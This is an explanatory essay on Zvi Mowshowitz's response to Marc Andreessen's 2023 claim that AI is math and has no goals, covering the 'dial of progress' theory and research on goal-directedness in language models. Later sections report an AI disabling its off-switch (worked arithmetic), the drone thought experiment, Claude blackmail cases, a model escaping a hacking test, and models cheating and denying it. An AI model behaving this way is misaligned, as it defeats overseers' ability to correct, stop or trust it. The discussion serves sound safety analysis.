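# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is math and has no goals

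## Andreessen's case that AI is math and has no goals

Marc Andreessen is an American investor and software engineer who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he is a general partner. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long weekly reviews of AI news and takes seriously the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. In June 2023, Andreessen published an essay arguing that AI is math and code, has no goals, and so will not try to kill anyone. Mowshowitz drafted detailed responses to its arguments but deleted them. He instead published a short dismissal, followed by an essay on why people make such arguments.

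Mowshowitz and Andreessen disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Mowshowitz often calls it "extinction risk." The AI systems people had most in mind in 2023 were language models such as ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Language models now also operate software tools, so they can work as agents, choosing and carrying out a series of actions to reach an outcome.

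People use the word "goal" in two senses. One is a felt desire, such as a hungry person's desire for food. In the other, behavioural sense, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program finds another route to checkmate when an opponent blocks its attack, though nobody supposes it longs to win. Andreessen does not separate the two senses in his essay, and the strength of his argument depends largely on which one it requires.

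### The essay and its occasion

Andreessen published the roughly 7,000-word *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on 6 June. Fortune (2023) covered it the same day, describing him as known for a tech-centric, libertarian outlook and recalling his 2011 essay on how software was "eating the world".

In most of the new essay, Andreessen argues for optimism about AI. He writes that intelligence improves almost every outcome in human life, from health and income to the settling of conflicts, so adding machine intelligence to human intelligence should improve them further. He expects every child to have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist to have an AI collaborator. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because he thinks commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions under pressure.

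He then takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the last, saying that AI will make life easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. The "no goals" argument is part of his answer to the first fear. It concerns what AI might do of its own accord, so a reader could accept it and still worry a great deal about what people will do with AI.

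Later that month Andreessen explained his reasons for writing to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He said in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that the technology industry has a duty to explain itself, and that AI was changing so fast that it surprised even him every day. He was also frustrated that a "hysterical" movement against AI had, in his view, gained a louder voice than calmer people had in Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and he felt he could no longer let its calls for regulation go unanswered. He likened this frustration to the feeling behind his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", which he wrote when New York City was asking the public to donate rain ponchos for hospital staff to wear.

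### The argument step by step

The core of the argument takes up only a few sentences of the essay. Andreessen does not number his steps, but together with his opening definition of AI they come to this:

1. AI is a computer program like any other. It runs, takes input, processes it and generates output.
2. The motives that lead living things to fight and kill come from evolution, which over billions of years has entered animals and people in a contest for survival.
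3. AI is not alive and has no such history, so it does not want anything and has no goals.
4. People build AI, own it, use it and control it.
5. Therefore AI will not at some point develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us.

Andreessen calls the contrary view a "category error", a philosophical term for attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as weight to a number. He writes that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will."

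Andreessen's claims about life and evolution are meant to show that AI has no motive to harm anyone, while his claim about ownership and control is meant to show that it would have no opportunity. He spends nearly all his effort on motive and asserts control only in a phrase.

Andreessen's case is stronger than his toaster comparison suggests. People readily see minds in machines, and many stories encourage them to. Andreessen mentions the myth of Prometheus, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, and argues that such tales stir up emotion where analysis is needed. Language models strengthen the tendency because they learn from text written by people, who often write about what they want and fear. A chatbot's statement that it wants to be free is poor evidence that it does, since a program that imitates human writing would produce such statements whether or not it had that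 wish.

In the Thompson interview, Andreessen put more weight than he had in the essay on the question of where an AI's drive to survive or dominate would come from. He said that evolution works through conflict, so every living creature carries an inclination to fight "at a very deep genetic level". Machine intelligence, he argued, has no four billion years of conflict behind it, only what its designers put in. He accused the people he calls doomers of expecting a built thing to behave as if it had evolved. Thompson, who largely agreed, added that human drives and emotions arise in the older parts of the brain, while the neocortex, which evolved later, supplies the reasoning. He suggested that an AI system might be something like a neocortex on its own. Anyone who predicts that an intelligent machine will seek power does need to explain why it would, since intelligence alone is not obviously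 enough.

Andreessen's essay denies that AI wants anything, yet it promises tutors that are "infinitely compassionate" and offers children a machine version of infinite love. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, called this a bait and switch because Andreessen gives AI human virtues when discussing its benefits but treats it as mere code when discussing its dangers. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, not what it feels. That is a reasonable answer, but if compassion can be defined by behaviour, it is hard to see why goals can't be.

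### The testable hypothesis and the Baptists

Andreessen calls the position of those who disagree with him unscientific. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says they mostly don't answer, except to retort that he cannot prove a catastrophe won't happen. He finds this especially galling because of the measures some of them want, which he describes as ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres. Jacobs objected that the most drastic of these proposals came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is hardly typical of AI's critics, and that Andreessen treats the extreme as the norm.

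In the essay, Andreessen also borrows a theory of motives from the economics of regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks are now much larger.

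Andreessen concedes that impugning motives is not sufficient and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. A few paragraphs later, he says the position of people worried about AI is so extreme that he will question their motives anyway. He suggests that some people who build AI while warning against it confess guilt over their work to make it seem important. Others, he says, "are paid to be doomers" as AI safety experts. He compares the movement to a millenarian cult that expects an apocalypse followed by a purified world.

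None of this bears on whether software can have goals. Jacobs agrees with Andreessen that there is no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he still thought Andreessen had resorted to name-calling instead of giving an answer. The test of financial interest also applies to Andreessen. TIME, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. By his own standard, that would give him a stake in the outcome, though it would not make him wrong.

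### How he defended it in June 2023

Andreessen made his case to two interviewers that month. On 28 June the neuroscientist and podcast host Sam Harris released *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), which covers the significance of evolution, the state of language models and the alignment problem, or how to get an AI system to pursue what people intend. The interview with Thompson shows in the most detail how Andreessen handles objections.

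Thompson began with an analogy to chimpanzees, who might once have reassured each other that it was fine for humans to evolve and become smarter, and who now live in zoos. He asked why AI should be different. Andreessen replied that AI is a machine, not another animal or another kind of human, and then made the argument from evolution.

Thompson then raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a highly capable AI told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach into them, including people. The AI needs no evolved instinct or malice to do this, only a badly chosen objective. The example rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. Andreessen called the thesis a sleight of hand. He said it requires a machine brilliant enough to evade every control, make its own chips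 and manipulate people, yet so stupid that it cares only about paperclips.

Thompson then made his best objection, asking whether Andreessen's own view was also an orthogonality argument, since it had AI far surpassing people in intelligence while lacking any will or drive. Andreessen didn't really answer this. He compared the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, and complained that under it AI behaves in none of the ways one would expect of "normal people or things". This complaint is odd because he had just insisted that AI should not be expected to behave like a person.

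His next point was more substantial. Doomers say that a world-conquering AI would be incapable of moral reasoning, and he thought anyone could immediately disprove this by having a moral argument with GPT, Bard or Bing, which were already good at it. He was right that they were good at it, and this counts against the idea of a superintelligence too simple-minded to understand ethics. But a system that can reason about morality may not act on its reasoning.

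Andreessen also said that he begins from "math and code" because he trained as an engineer, and an engineer first asks what a thing is. AI, he said, is matrix multiplication, linear algebra and some algorithms, all of which anyone can learn from a textbook. He called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* the doomers' catechism, and thought it offered extrapolations billions of years into the future and nothing that resembled engineering. He compared the inventors of the technology who share Bostrom's worry to the nuclear physicists, who he said were very good at physics but catastrophically bad at predicting its effects on society. When Thompson asked whether people might say the same of the man who built Netscape, Andreessen allowed that he was only one voice among many. He recommended the ordinary engineering practice of building the thing, testing it, finding the risks and then working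 out how to contain them.

Thompson turned the demand for a testable hypothesis back on Andreessen and asked what observation would count against his own position. "We have these systems today," Andreessen said, and asked whether they were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. Thompson mentioned his own strange encounter with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Andreessen laughed it off. When asked later whether anything could change his mind, Andreessen said it would change if an AI woke up one day and began doing very devious things that it had decided to do. His examples were an AI building its own chip plants or fusion generator, or hiring a hitman to kill him and leaving a trail of money that led back to the machine.

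He was partly joking, but someone could observe these events, so he had done what he accused the other side of failing to do. His test is also about behaviour. A system would meet it by deciding on its own to do devious things, and nobody would first have to show that it is alive or feels desire. The weakness is that the warning would come late, since an AI that can run a chip factory or arrange a murder is already very capable. Thompson suggested that there would still be time to pull the plug, but Andreessen went straight on to the hitman without saying whether he agreed.

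### What he says now

Andreessen's opinions carry more official weight than they did in 2023. He now advises the US president as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the notice for *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a June event at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Andreessen still seems to describe AI as code. In August 2025 his firm posted his conversation with James Ellis of the Hermitix podcast, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), and advertised it as explaining, among other things, why AI is "best understood as code".

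Andreessen is enthusiastic about agents. In April 2026 he appeared on Latent Space, a podcast for software engineers. A summary of the interview, *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), reports that he ranked the combination of two agent systems, Pi and OpenClaw, among the ten most important software breakthroughs ever. He valued them for joining a language model to the Unix shell, the text interface through which programmers give a computer commands. The resulting agents can switch models and modify themselves. Another set of notes on the interview, *Marc Andreessen on Latent Space* (2026), lists the parts he would combine to make an agent, which are a language model, a shell, a file system, notes in plain text files, and cron, a standard utility that starts programs at set times. The agent's state is stored in the files, so it survives a change of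 model.

Every component Andreessen lists is still software, but the agent they make up is quite different from the AI of June 2023, which Fortune (2023) paraphrased him as calling just a technical development that responds to prompts. The agent keeps records of its work, can start on a schedule without anyone typing a prompt, and can rewrite parts of itself. Listing its components does not settle whether the assembled system has a goal in the behavioural sense. Andreessen has not moved towards the worried side on timing, either. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a16z's own posting of the interview, credits him with the view that utopians and doomers alike expect change to come too fast because they overlook the messy reality of a world of eight billion people.

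In another 2026 interview, Andreessen reportedly discussed a case of AI misbehaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had traced instances of blackmail by Claude to writing about dangerous AI in its training data. Andreessen said the doomers had written the dystopian scenarios, and the model had trained on them and was now acting them out. He recommended not building a killer AI, and then not training it on text that tells it to be one. He attributes the problem to people, as in the 2023 essay, but also seems to grant that a model can pick up harmful behaviour that nobody meant to design into it.

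## What Mowshowitz published in reply

Mowshowitz responded within days in *AI #15: The Principle of Charity* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter. He wrote that two people he greatly respected had published "remarkably terrible" arguments. He had written detailed responses but deleted them after deciding that they missed the point. He said he would explain the following week what he thought was going on.

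He did not name the two people in that introduction, but in the promised essay, *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he identified them as Andreessen and the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen. Cowen had criticised a one-sentence public statement, signed by the leaders of the biggest AI labs and many researchers, that AI poses a risk of extinction. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the deleted drafts said about goals.

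In his next weekly issue, Mowshowitz explained more fully why he had deleted them. He had found it very hard to write a point-by-point rebuttal without ranting, and he saw no use in offering counterarguments to people who might not believe their own arguments. The second reason depends largely on whether he was right to doubt Andreessen's and Cowen's sincerity.

### The short dismissal

In a paragraph further down in *AI #15*, Mowshowitz wrote that Andreessen's only worry about AI was that it might not advance fast enough, and that his arguments were "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author". He suggested that anyone who thought the name-calling in the AI debate was over should look at Andreessen's essay and the reaction to it. He was deeply sympathetic to what he took to be Andreessen's motives, but not to his method. He did not answer any particular claim in the essay, including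 the one Fortune used to sum it up, that AI has no goals because it is not alive.

Mowshowitz referred readers to other people's criticism of the essay. The AI researcher Sherjil Ozair had called it "Cargo Cult Optimism", after the expression for copying the outward form of something without what makes it work. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, had told the policy journalist Matthew Yglesias that the right word for Andreessen's case against extinction risk was Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why someone holds a view instead of showing that it is wrong. Yglesias, who had noticed that the essay lacked an actual argument, welcomed the word.

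The charge fits much of the essay. Andreessen writes at length about bootleggers, paid doomers and apocalyptic cults, none of which could show that software lacks goals. But his few sentences on life and evolution do argue the point, and a critic has to answer them. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, whom Mowshowitz quoted in the same issue, was fairer to Andreessen. Shear thought Andreessen's position was wrong but at least coherent on the surface. The view he found crazy was that AI might well cause extinction and that everyone should relax until more is known.

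### Remarks on goals in the same issue

Several other passages in *AI #15* bear on whether AI can have goals. Mowshowitz wrote them about the week's news or other people's arguments and addressed none of them to Andreessen. They give some idea of how he thinks about the subject but are no substitute for the reply he deleted.

The longest concerns a drone simulation that Vice reported the US Air Force had run. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story, then said he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment. In the story, the drone earned points only for destroying its target, and a human operator could call off the strike. The drone killed the operator and, when its trainers penalised it for that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Mowshowitz had held the story back the week before because it illustrated the problem too perfectly, but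 he admitted afterwards that he had still given too little weight to the possibility that it was made up.

The story was made up, so it is not evidence of what real drones do. But Mowshowitz thought such behaviour would be within "established expectations" if the scoring rewarded it, the simulation allowed it, and the system had some way to discover the option. He pointed to AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's collection of real cases in which AI systems followed their instructions literally but defeated their purpose. On this account, a drone could learn the behaviour by searching for ways to score points under a rule its trainers chose, without malice or an evolutionary past. This is at least a possible answer to Andreessen's question about where a machine's drive would come from.

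Mowshowitz also commented on chatbots that developers train to be harmless. The AI researcher Nora Belrose had warned that such training sets the AI against some of its users. A user may plan many steps ahead to get a forbidden answer, and to stop such a user the AI would have to become an agent too, which she considered dangerous. Mowshowitz added that an AI cannot be both harmless and useful without making active decisions about what counts as harm and how to avoid it. "Sounds like an agent?" he asked. His point holds only for systems that have to judge consequences, because a filter that blocks a list of forbidden words makes no such decisions. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, gave an example, saying that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had inferred hostile intentions in its users and run searches that nobody asked for, sometimes to uphold its rules and sometimes to oppose them.

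Mowshowitz also discussed a TIME article by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement. Hendrycks argued that competition among AIs would work like natural selection, making them harder to control, tending to favour selfish behaviour, and probably giving them habits of self-preservation. Mowshowitz put it more simply, writing that if something fitter enters a system, whoever is less fit should beware, which here means humans.

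This bears on Andreessen's argument from evolution, since Hendrycks could grant that AI has no history of struggle and reply that the struggle is about to start. Mowshowitz's version hardly depends on AI having goals, just as grey squirrels displaced red squirrels across most of England without intending to. But he gave the argument only a couple of sentences and did not say what makes an AI fit. If people decide which AI systems to copy, they may select for obedience, as breeders did with dogs. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection, that evolution had designed everything on Earth and there was no special reason to fear it in AI. Mowshowitz answered that the problem was the resulting lack of humans.

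Crowley had once asked what someone would have to read in a blog post, or see in a video, to conclude that an AI now had agency. The answers varied widely, but Mowshowitz thought almost all of them were poor, and remarked that people are bad at this kind of task. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, at least for agency. Mowshowitz also thought that in some key areas of AI safety, a system should count as unsafe until someone proves otherwise, though he accepted that anyone who argues this must first persuade people of it.

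### The dial

In *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz tried to explain why two intelligent people who wanted good things for the world would make such bad arguments. He answered that they believed public debate in 2023 could not handle nuance.

Mowshowitz describes a belief in a single dial that controls how freely people can build and invent, in housing and energy as much as in AI. Everyone's small decisions about permits, rules and prohibitions add up to its setting. When the dial goes up, people build and discover more, and some of them get hurt or lose their jobs. When it goes down, life feels safer, established interests do well, and the economy stagnates. Believers in the dial think civilisation will perish if it goes too low.

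Such a person might agree that AI could kill everyone. Ideally, he would favour progress almost everywhere and make one careful exception for the most dangerous AI. But he thinks politics cannot do that. The public would hear the warning as a complaint about progress in general, and the dial would go down everywhere. Even the rules on AI would protect established companies and restrict ordinary useful products without reducing the risk of extinction. So he concludes that he should cheer for progress by whatever means work. He cares less about whether each of his arguments is true than about which way it pushes the dial. If he wants to reduce the risk of extinction, he works quietly with officials and people in the labs.

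Mowshowitz offered the Covid pandemic as a parallel. Governments could have judged each measure by its drawbacks and its effect on infections. Instead, he wrote, most people joined one of two camps that fought over a single dial. One always wanted more restrictions and the other wanted life to return to normal. But they did not fight over everything, and policy gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces, outdoor gatherings and risky activities such as singing. He credited this to people who kept saying that they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the foolish one. The example is therefore evidence both for and against the view that such debates are fought over a single dial.

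He then posed a harder case for his own side, in which someone had strong evidence of a 50% chance that Covid would mutate into a threat to human survival unless the world suppressed it. Slightly stricter rules would hardly help, and the measures that would help were far outside what politicians would consider. Joining the pro-restriction camp might only make things worse. He asked what that person should have done and answered only, "Good question."

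If Mowshowitz controlled the dial of progress, he would turn it as high as it goes, even though that would speed up AI and might get everyone killed. He reasoned that people in a prosperous society with a hopeful future would feel less desperate for AI to rescue them and would find it easier to speak up when something looked wrong. If AI and everything else had separate dials, turning up everything else would reduce the pressure to turn up AI. He thought Andreessen and Cowen had come to treat AI as their last hope because they were losing the general fight for progress. According to Fortune, Andreessen complained later that month that the people "freaking out" about AI had never bothered to make the positive case, which was not true of Mowshowitz.

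He ended with several offers. Both sides could drop the pretence and openly discuss how far the single-dial theory is true. People worried about extinction could concentrate on persuading insiders instead of the public, in return for private help with labs and officials. They could also ask for less of a slowdown and more spending on safety. He cited a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that developers match every dollar they spend on advancing AI with about a dollar on making sure it does not kill us. Finally, those worried about extinction could campaign harder for progress in areas such as housing, energy and medicine, and Andreessen's side could focus on those areas too and decline to discuss extinction in public.

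### Explaining motives in place of an answer

Mowshowitz lists Bulverism among the tactics that believers in the dial resort to. He then spends most of the essay explaining why Andreessen and Cowen make their arguments. He says these arguments have obvious, decisive replies, but he doesn't give the replies. By Lewis's definition this is Bulverism too, because he doesn't first show that the view is wrong.

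Mowshowitz had objected to the same treatment himself. In *AI #15* he was angry with the writer Mike Solana for claiming that nearly everyone who professed to fear AI was lying to seem important. Mowshowitz was much kinder to Andreessen than Solana was to the people who signed the statement. He called his own account a theory, credited Andreessen with good intentions and asked for correction. But he explained why Andreessen was wrong without showing that he was, so a reader who believed that software cannot have goals would find nothing in the essay to change his mind.

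There is also reason to doubt that the explanation fits Andreessen, although his frustration over unanswered calls for regulation gives it some support. Someone who cared only about the dial would probably not have conceded that AI will help bad people do bad things. Andreessen also stood by the argument from evolution when Thompson pressed him, and he sounds as if he believes it.

One reader commented under the Substack essay that Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were more likely "doing normal motivated reasoning", having settled on a conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require either man to be strategic or insincere. If Andreessen believed what he wrote, a direct rebuttal would have been to the point, and the piece Mowshowitz deleted was more useful than the one he published.

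Another commenter liked the theory but wondered how many people knowingly push on a dial. He had looked for someone who would admit to it in private and found no one. A third pointed out that most people already accept strict controls on superweapons without feeling that they have turned against progress, because they don't think of weapons as progress. If that is right, a narrow exception for dangerous AI is less hopeless than someone who believes in the dial would think.

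Mowshowitz defended his account of Cowen in the same thread. A reader noted that Cowen is more nuanced on subjects such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows for some nuance, because Cowen thinks that going too far provokes a backlash. This may be true, but the theory is hard to refute if both blunt and careful statements count in its favour. The same reader suggested that Cowen was hinting to people worried about AI that they should find better talking points. Mowshowitz thought this too clever to work, and said that Cowen's advice often made no sense. For instance, Cowen had asked why car dealers in Republican states had not signed the statement on extinction, given their political influence.

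Hanson, whom the essay also discussed, objected that "expecting human extinction" did not describe his view. He expects humanity's descendants to change a great deal, and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct because we differ from them. Mowshowitz apologised for not checking with him first and rewrote the passage to say that Hanson expects machines to replace biological humans and mostly not to share our values. Hanson replied that "mostly" was too strong. Mowshowitz had misdescribed Hanson's view even though the two had discussed the subject and Hanson's position was on record, so his account of Andreessen's unstated reasons deserves even more caution.

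A reader asked how a theory that Andreessen champions building everywhere could fit with his being a NIMBY, someone who opposes construction near his own home. The reader thought Andreessen was mainly presenting himself as a visionary to attract start-ups and investors. This is also a guess about his motives, and it answers the claim that AI has no goals no better than the first theory does.

### What followed

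Mowshowitz does not appear to have published a direct answer to "AI is math" or "AI has no goals" in the rest of 2023 or since. Soon after Andreessen's essay appeared, he recommended a point-by-point reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which he thought was more polite than his own would have been. Andreessen quickly blocked Patel on Twitter.

On 27 June Mowshowitz recorded an interview with the economist Russ Roberts, released on 7 August as EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023). He told Roberts that AI was likely to end badly unless people took serious action. He also gave a milder version of the dial theory, in which the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume that everyone must be either for or against technological progress. This version is easier to defend than the one in the essay, because people can make that assumption without noticing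 and still be sincere.

A reader on Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter, later credited Mowshowitz with identifying a "dial of progress fallacy" in connection with Cowen and AI. Mowshowitz had been less dismissive of the idea, since he thought that in practice the dial "somewhat exists".

Mowshowitz has continued to argue about extinction risk, increasingly by pointing to actual events. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discussed an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the host asked whether he blamed reckless operators or something more basic about such systems, he blamed both. He thought the incident had gone as writers on LessWrong, a forum long concerned with AI risk, had predicted. He was even grateful for the carelessness because it had let the failure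 appear in an easily preventable form, though it also let everyone say that the operators were just incompetent.

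## Whether software can have goals, and whether the danger depends on it

Mowshowitz's essay leaves open whether something that is math can have goals, whether a system must want to harm anyone to be dangerous, and what current AI systems do.

### Math and the thermostat

A thermostat set to 20°C follows one rule: it heats the room when the temperature is below 20°C. The rule is pure math, a function that takes a number and returns "on" or "off". Suppose somebody opens a window in January and the room cools to 17°C. The heating comes on and stays on until the room is back at 20°C. This takes longer on a colder day, but the room still reaches 20°C if the heater is strong enough. In the behavioural sense, then, the thermostat has a very simple goal, even though it is not alive and has never had to struggle for survival.

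Andreessen's inference from "not alive" to "no goals" therefore fails for goals of this kind, and so does his inference from "math". A whole can have properties that its parts lack, as a chess program can play chess although no single line of its code can. Calling AI matrix multiplication accurately describes its operations but doesn't settle what the whole system does when something gets in its way.

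The thermostat example doesn't show that software could feel desire, since few people think a thermostat feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling requires a living body or could arise in any material with the right organisation. Andreessen may be right that no AI will ever want anything in this sense. But his conclusion that AI will not kill us is a prediction about behaviour, and it doesn't follow from a lack of feeling.

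Andreessen could reply that if a thermostat has a goal, the word means very little. That is partly fair. A thermostat has only one means of reaching its goal, and if somebody cuts the wire to the boiler, it does nothing. If somebody holds a candle under the sensor, the heating can stay off while the room freezes, because the thermostat's rule refers only to the sensor's reading. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to credit a system with a goal when doing so helps predict what it will do. This adds nothing for a thermostat, because its rule already predicts its behavior, but knowing that a chess program plays to win predicts its moves far better than most people could by reading its code. The risk depends on how many kinds of obstacle a system can get around, and by what means. It also matters whether the system can distort its own sensor readings, as the candle does,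 and a more capable system might find a way to do so.

Some of Andreessen's critics conclude too quickly that software has goals. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Andreessen argued that language models plainly have a goal, since developers train them to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. But the training procedure lowers this number by adjusting the model. The finished model need not try to lower it, just as people use contraception although evolution favoured ancestors who had children. The same reader suggested that training could also produce other goals. That is possible, but only evidence about the models can show whether it happens.

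### Danger without a wish to harm

In his reply, which Mowshowitz had recommended, Patel pointed out that the builders of the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and biologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. The second example assumes that Covid came from a laboratory, which is disputed, but Chernobyl is enough to show that a machine without goals can cause a disaster its builders did not want. Patel also stressed that AI is potentially more powerful than any human. One reader objected that Andreessen had promised only to augment human intelligence, and was told that such power follows from what Andreessen expects AI to be able to do.

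Chernobyl shows that a machine can kill people without a motive, but a failing reactor does not act to stop people from shutting it down. People who fear extinction from AI usually have in mind a system that would. Andreessen was right to ask Thompson where a machine would get the drive to do that.

A system could resist being switched off because of arithmetic, without any fear of death. A system with an ordinary task, such as compiling a report, might compare plans only by how likely each is to get the report done. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.9 if left running. If there is a 30% chance that someone switches it off first, its chance of success drops to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Disabling the switch first restores the chance to 0.9, so the system ranks that plan higher. The plan would still rank higher if disabling the switch took enough time to cut the chance of success to 0.8.

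The result does not depend on the task. If we replace the report with curing a disease or making paperclips, 0.9 is still higher than 0.63. Money, computing power and information also help with almost any task. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that this thesis is a key part of many accounts of how AI could do harm, including by deception and by seeking power.

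The system in the example disables its switch only if it counts nothing but success, foresees that someone may switch it off, and has some way to interfere. If its designers subtract 0.3 from the score of any plan that disables the switch, that plan scores 0.6 and the system leaves the switch alone. But it is hard to penalise every way the system could interfere. In the Air Force thought experiment, the drone found another way when its trainers penalised the first.

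A commenter under *The Dial of Progress*, citing a writer known as porby, denied that any of this applies to real AI. The commenter argued that current systems and the most plausible future ones have no incentive to learn instrumental goals. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and training corrects each prediction immediately, so the model gains nothing by acquiring resources or staying switched on. Systems that learn by trial and error, with great freedom to act, might learn such goals, but the commenter considered them essentially useless for building capable AI. If this is right, most of the case for expecting an AI that nobody could control would have no basis.

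This was a good objection in 2023, when next-word prediction made up most of a language model's training, but it is weaker now. Developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a desired result, and this has made cheating for the reward a hard problem, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever steps led to the result, which can include acquiring tools and information. Even a model trained only to predict text can plan in a sense, because if a user tells it to act as an agent with an objective, it will produce what such an agent would plausibly do next. The objection still has some force, because the switch-off example assumes a system that values only success, and nobody has shown that training must produce one.

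Another of Patel's readers thought the discussion premature. He wrote that regulating AI because someone can imagine a program escaping control makes as much sense as regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that eats through the Earth's core. At the time, people worried about AI relied heavily on thought experiments. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence about what AI agents do.

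### Measuring goals in language models

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates effort from skill. A weak chess player who concentrates is more goal-directed than a strong one who plays carelessly. They express it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

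A model scores 1 for goal-directedness if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it acts at random. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and its abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

The researchers tested the parts of a task separately to find out what each model's abilities would allow. In the tower task, a model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was unreliable. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The models often took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

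Those models were far from the single-minded planner in the switch-off example, which gives Andreessen's claim some support. But they differed in how goal-directed they were, and each was fairly consistent from task to task, so a flat statement that AI has no goals misses these differences of degree. The models are also old by now.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps heading for its goal when circumstances change. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, mazes drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids of each combination and ten attempts at each grid. The model made more wrong moves as the mazes got bigger and denser. The researchers then reflected, rotated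 or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, which changed the correct moves but not the difficulty. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance.

They also put a locked door in the way and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. So it mostly fetched the key when that helped it reach the goal, which is a simple example of instrumental behaviour. But without the door, 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. It seems to have had some tendency to go for keys even when they were useless, perhaps because keys in stories and games are usually worth having.

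The researchers could also decode several steps of a plan from the model's internal activity, along with a rough map of the grid that included the approximate positions of the model and the goal. All of this is math, and it represents a destination and a way of getting there, which is hard to reconcile with "no goals" in the behavioural sense. But the researchers assigned the goal and the model stuck to it, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a model to adopt goals of its own.

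### Ends that nobody assigned

Tests of cheating come closer to that. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in hacking exercises. It defined cheating as any attempt to reach the objective by breaking the rules or going outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). In one case a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code that contacted services outside the institute until it set off a security alarm.

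The institute cautioned that cheating does not show a human-like intent to deceive. Andreessen could fairly say the same. But the models were working towards a result by methods their instructions prohibited, which casts doubt on his assurance that people control AI.

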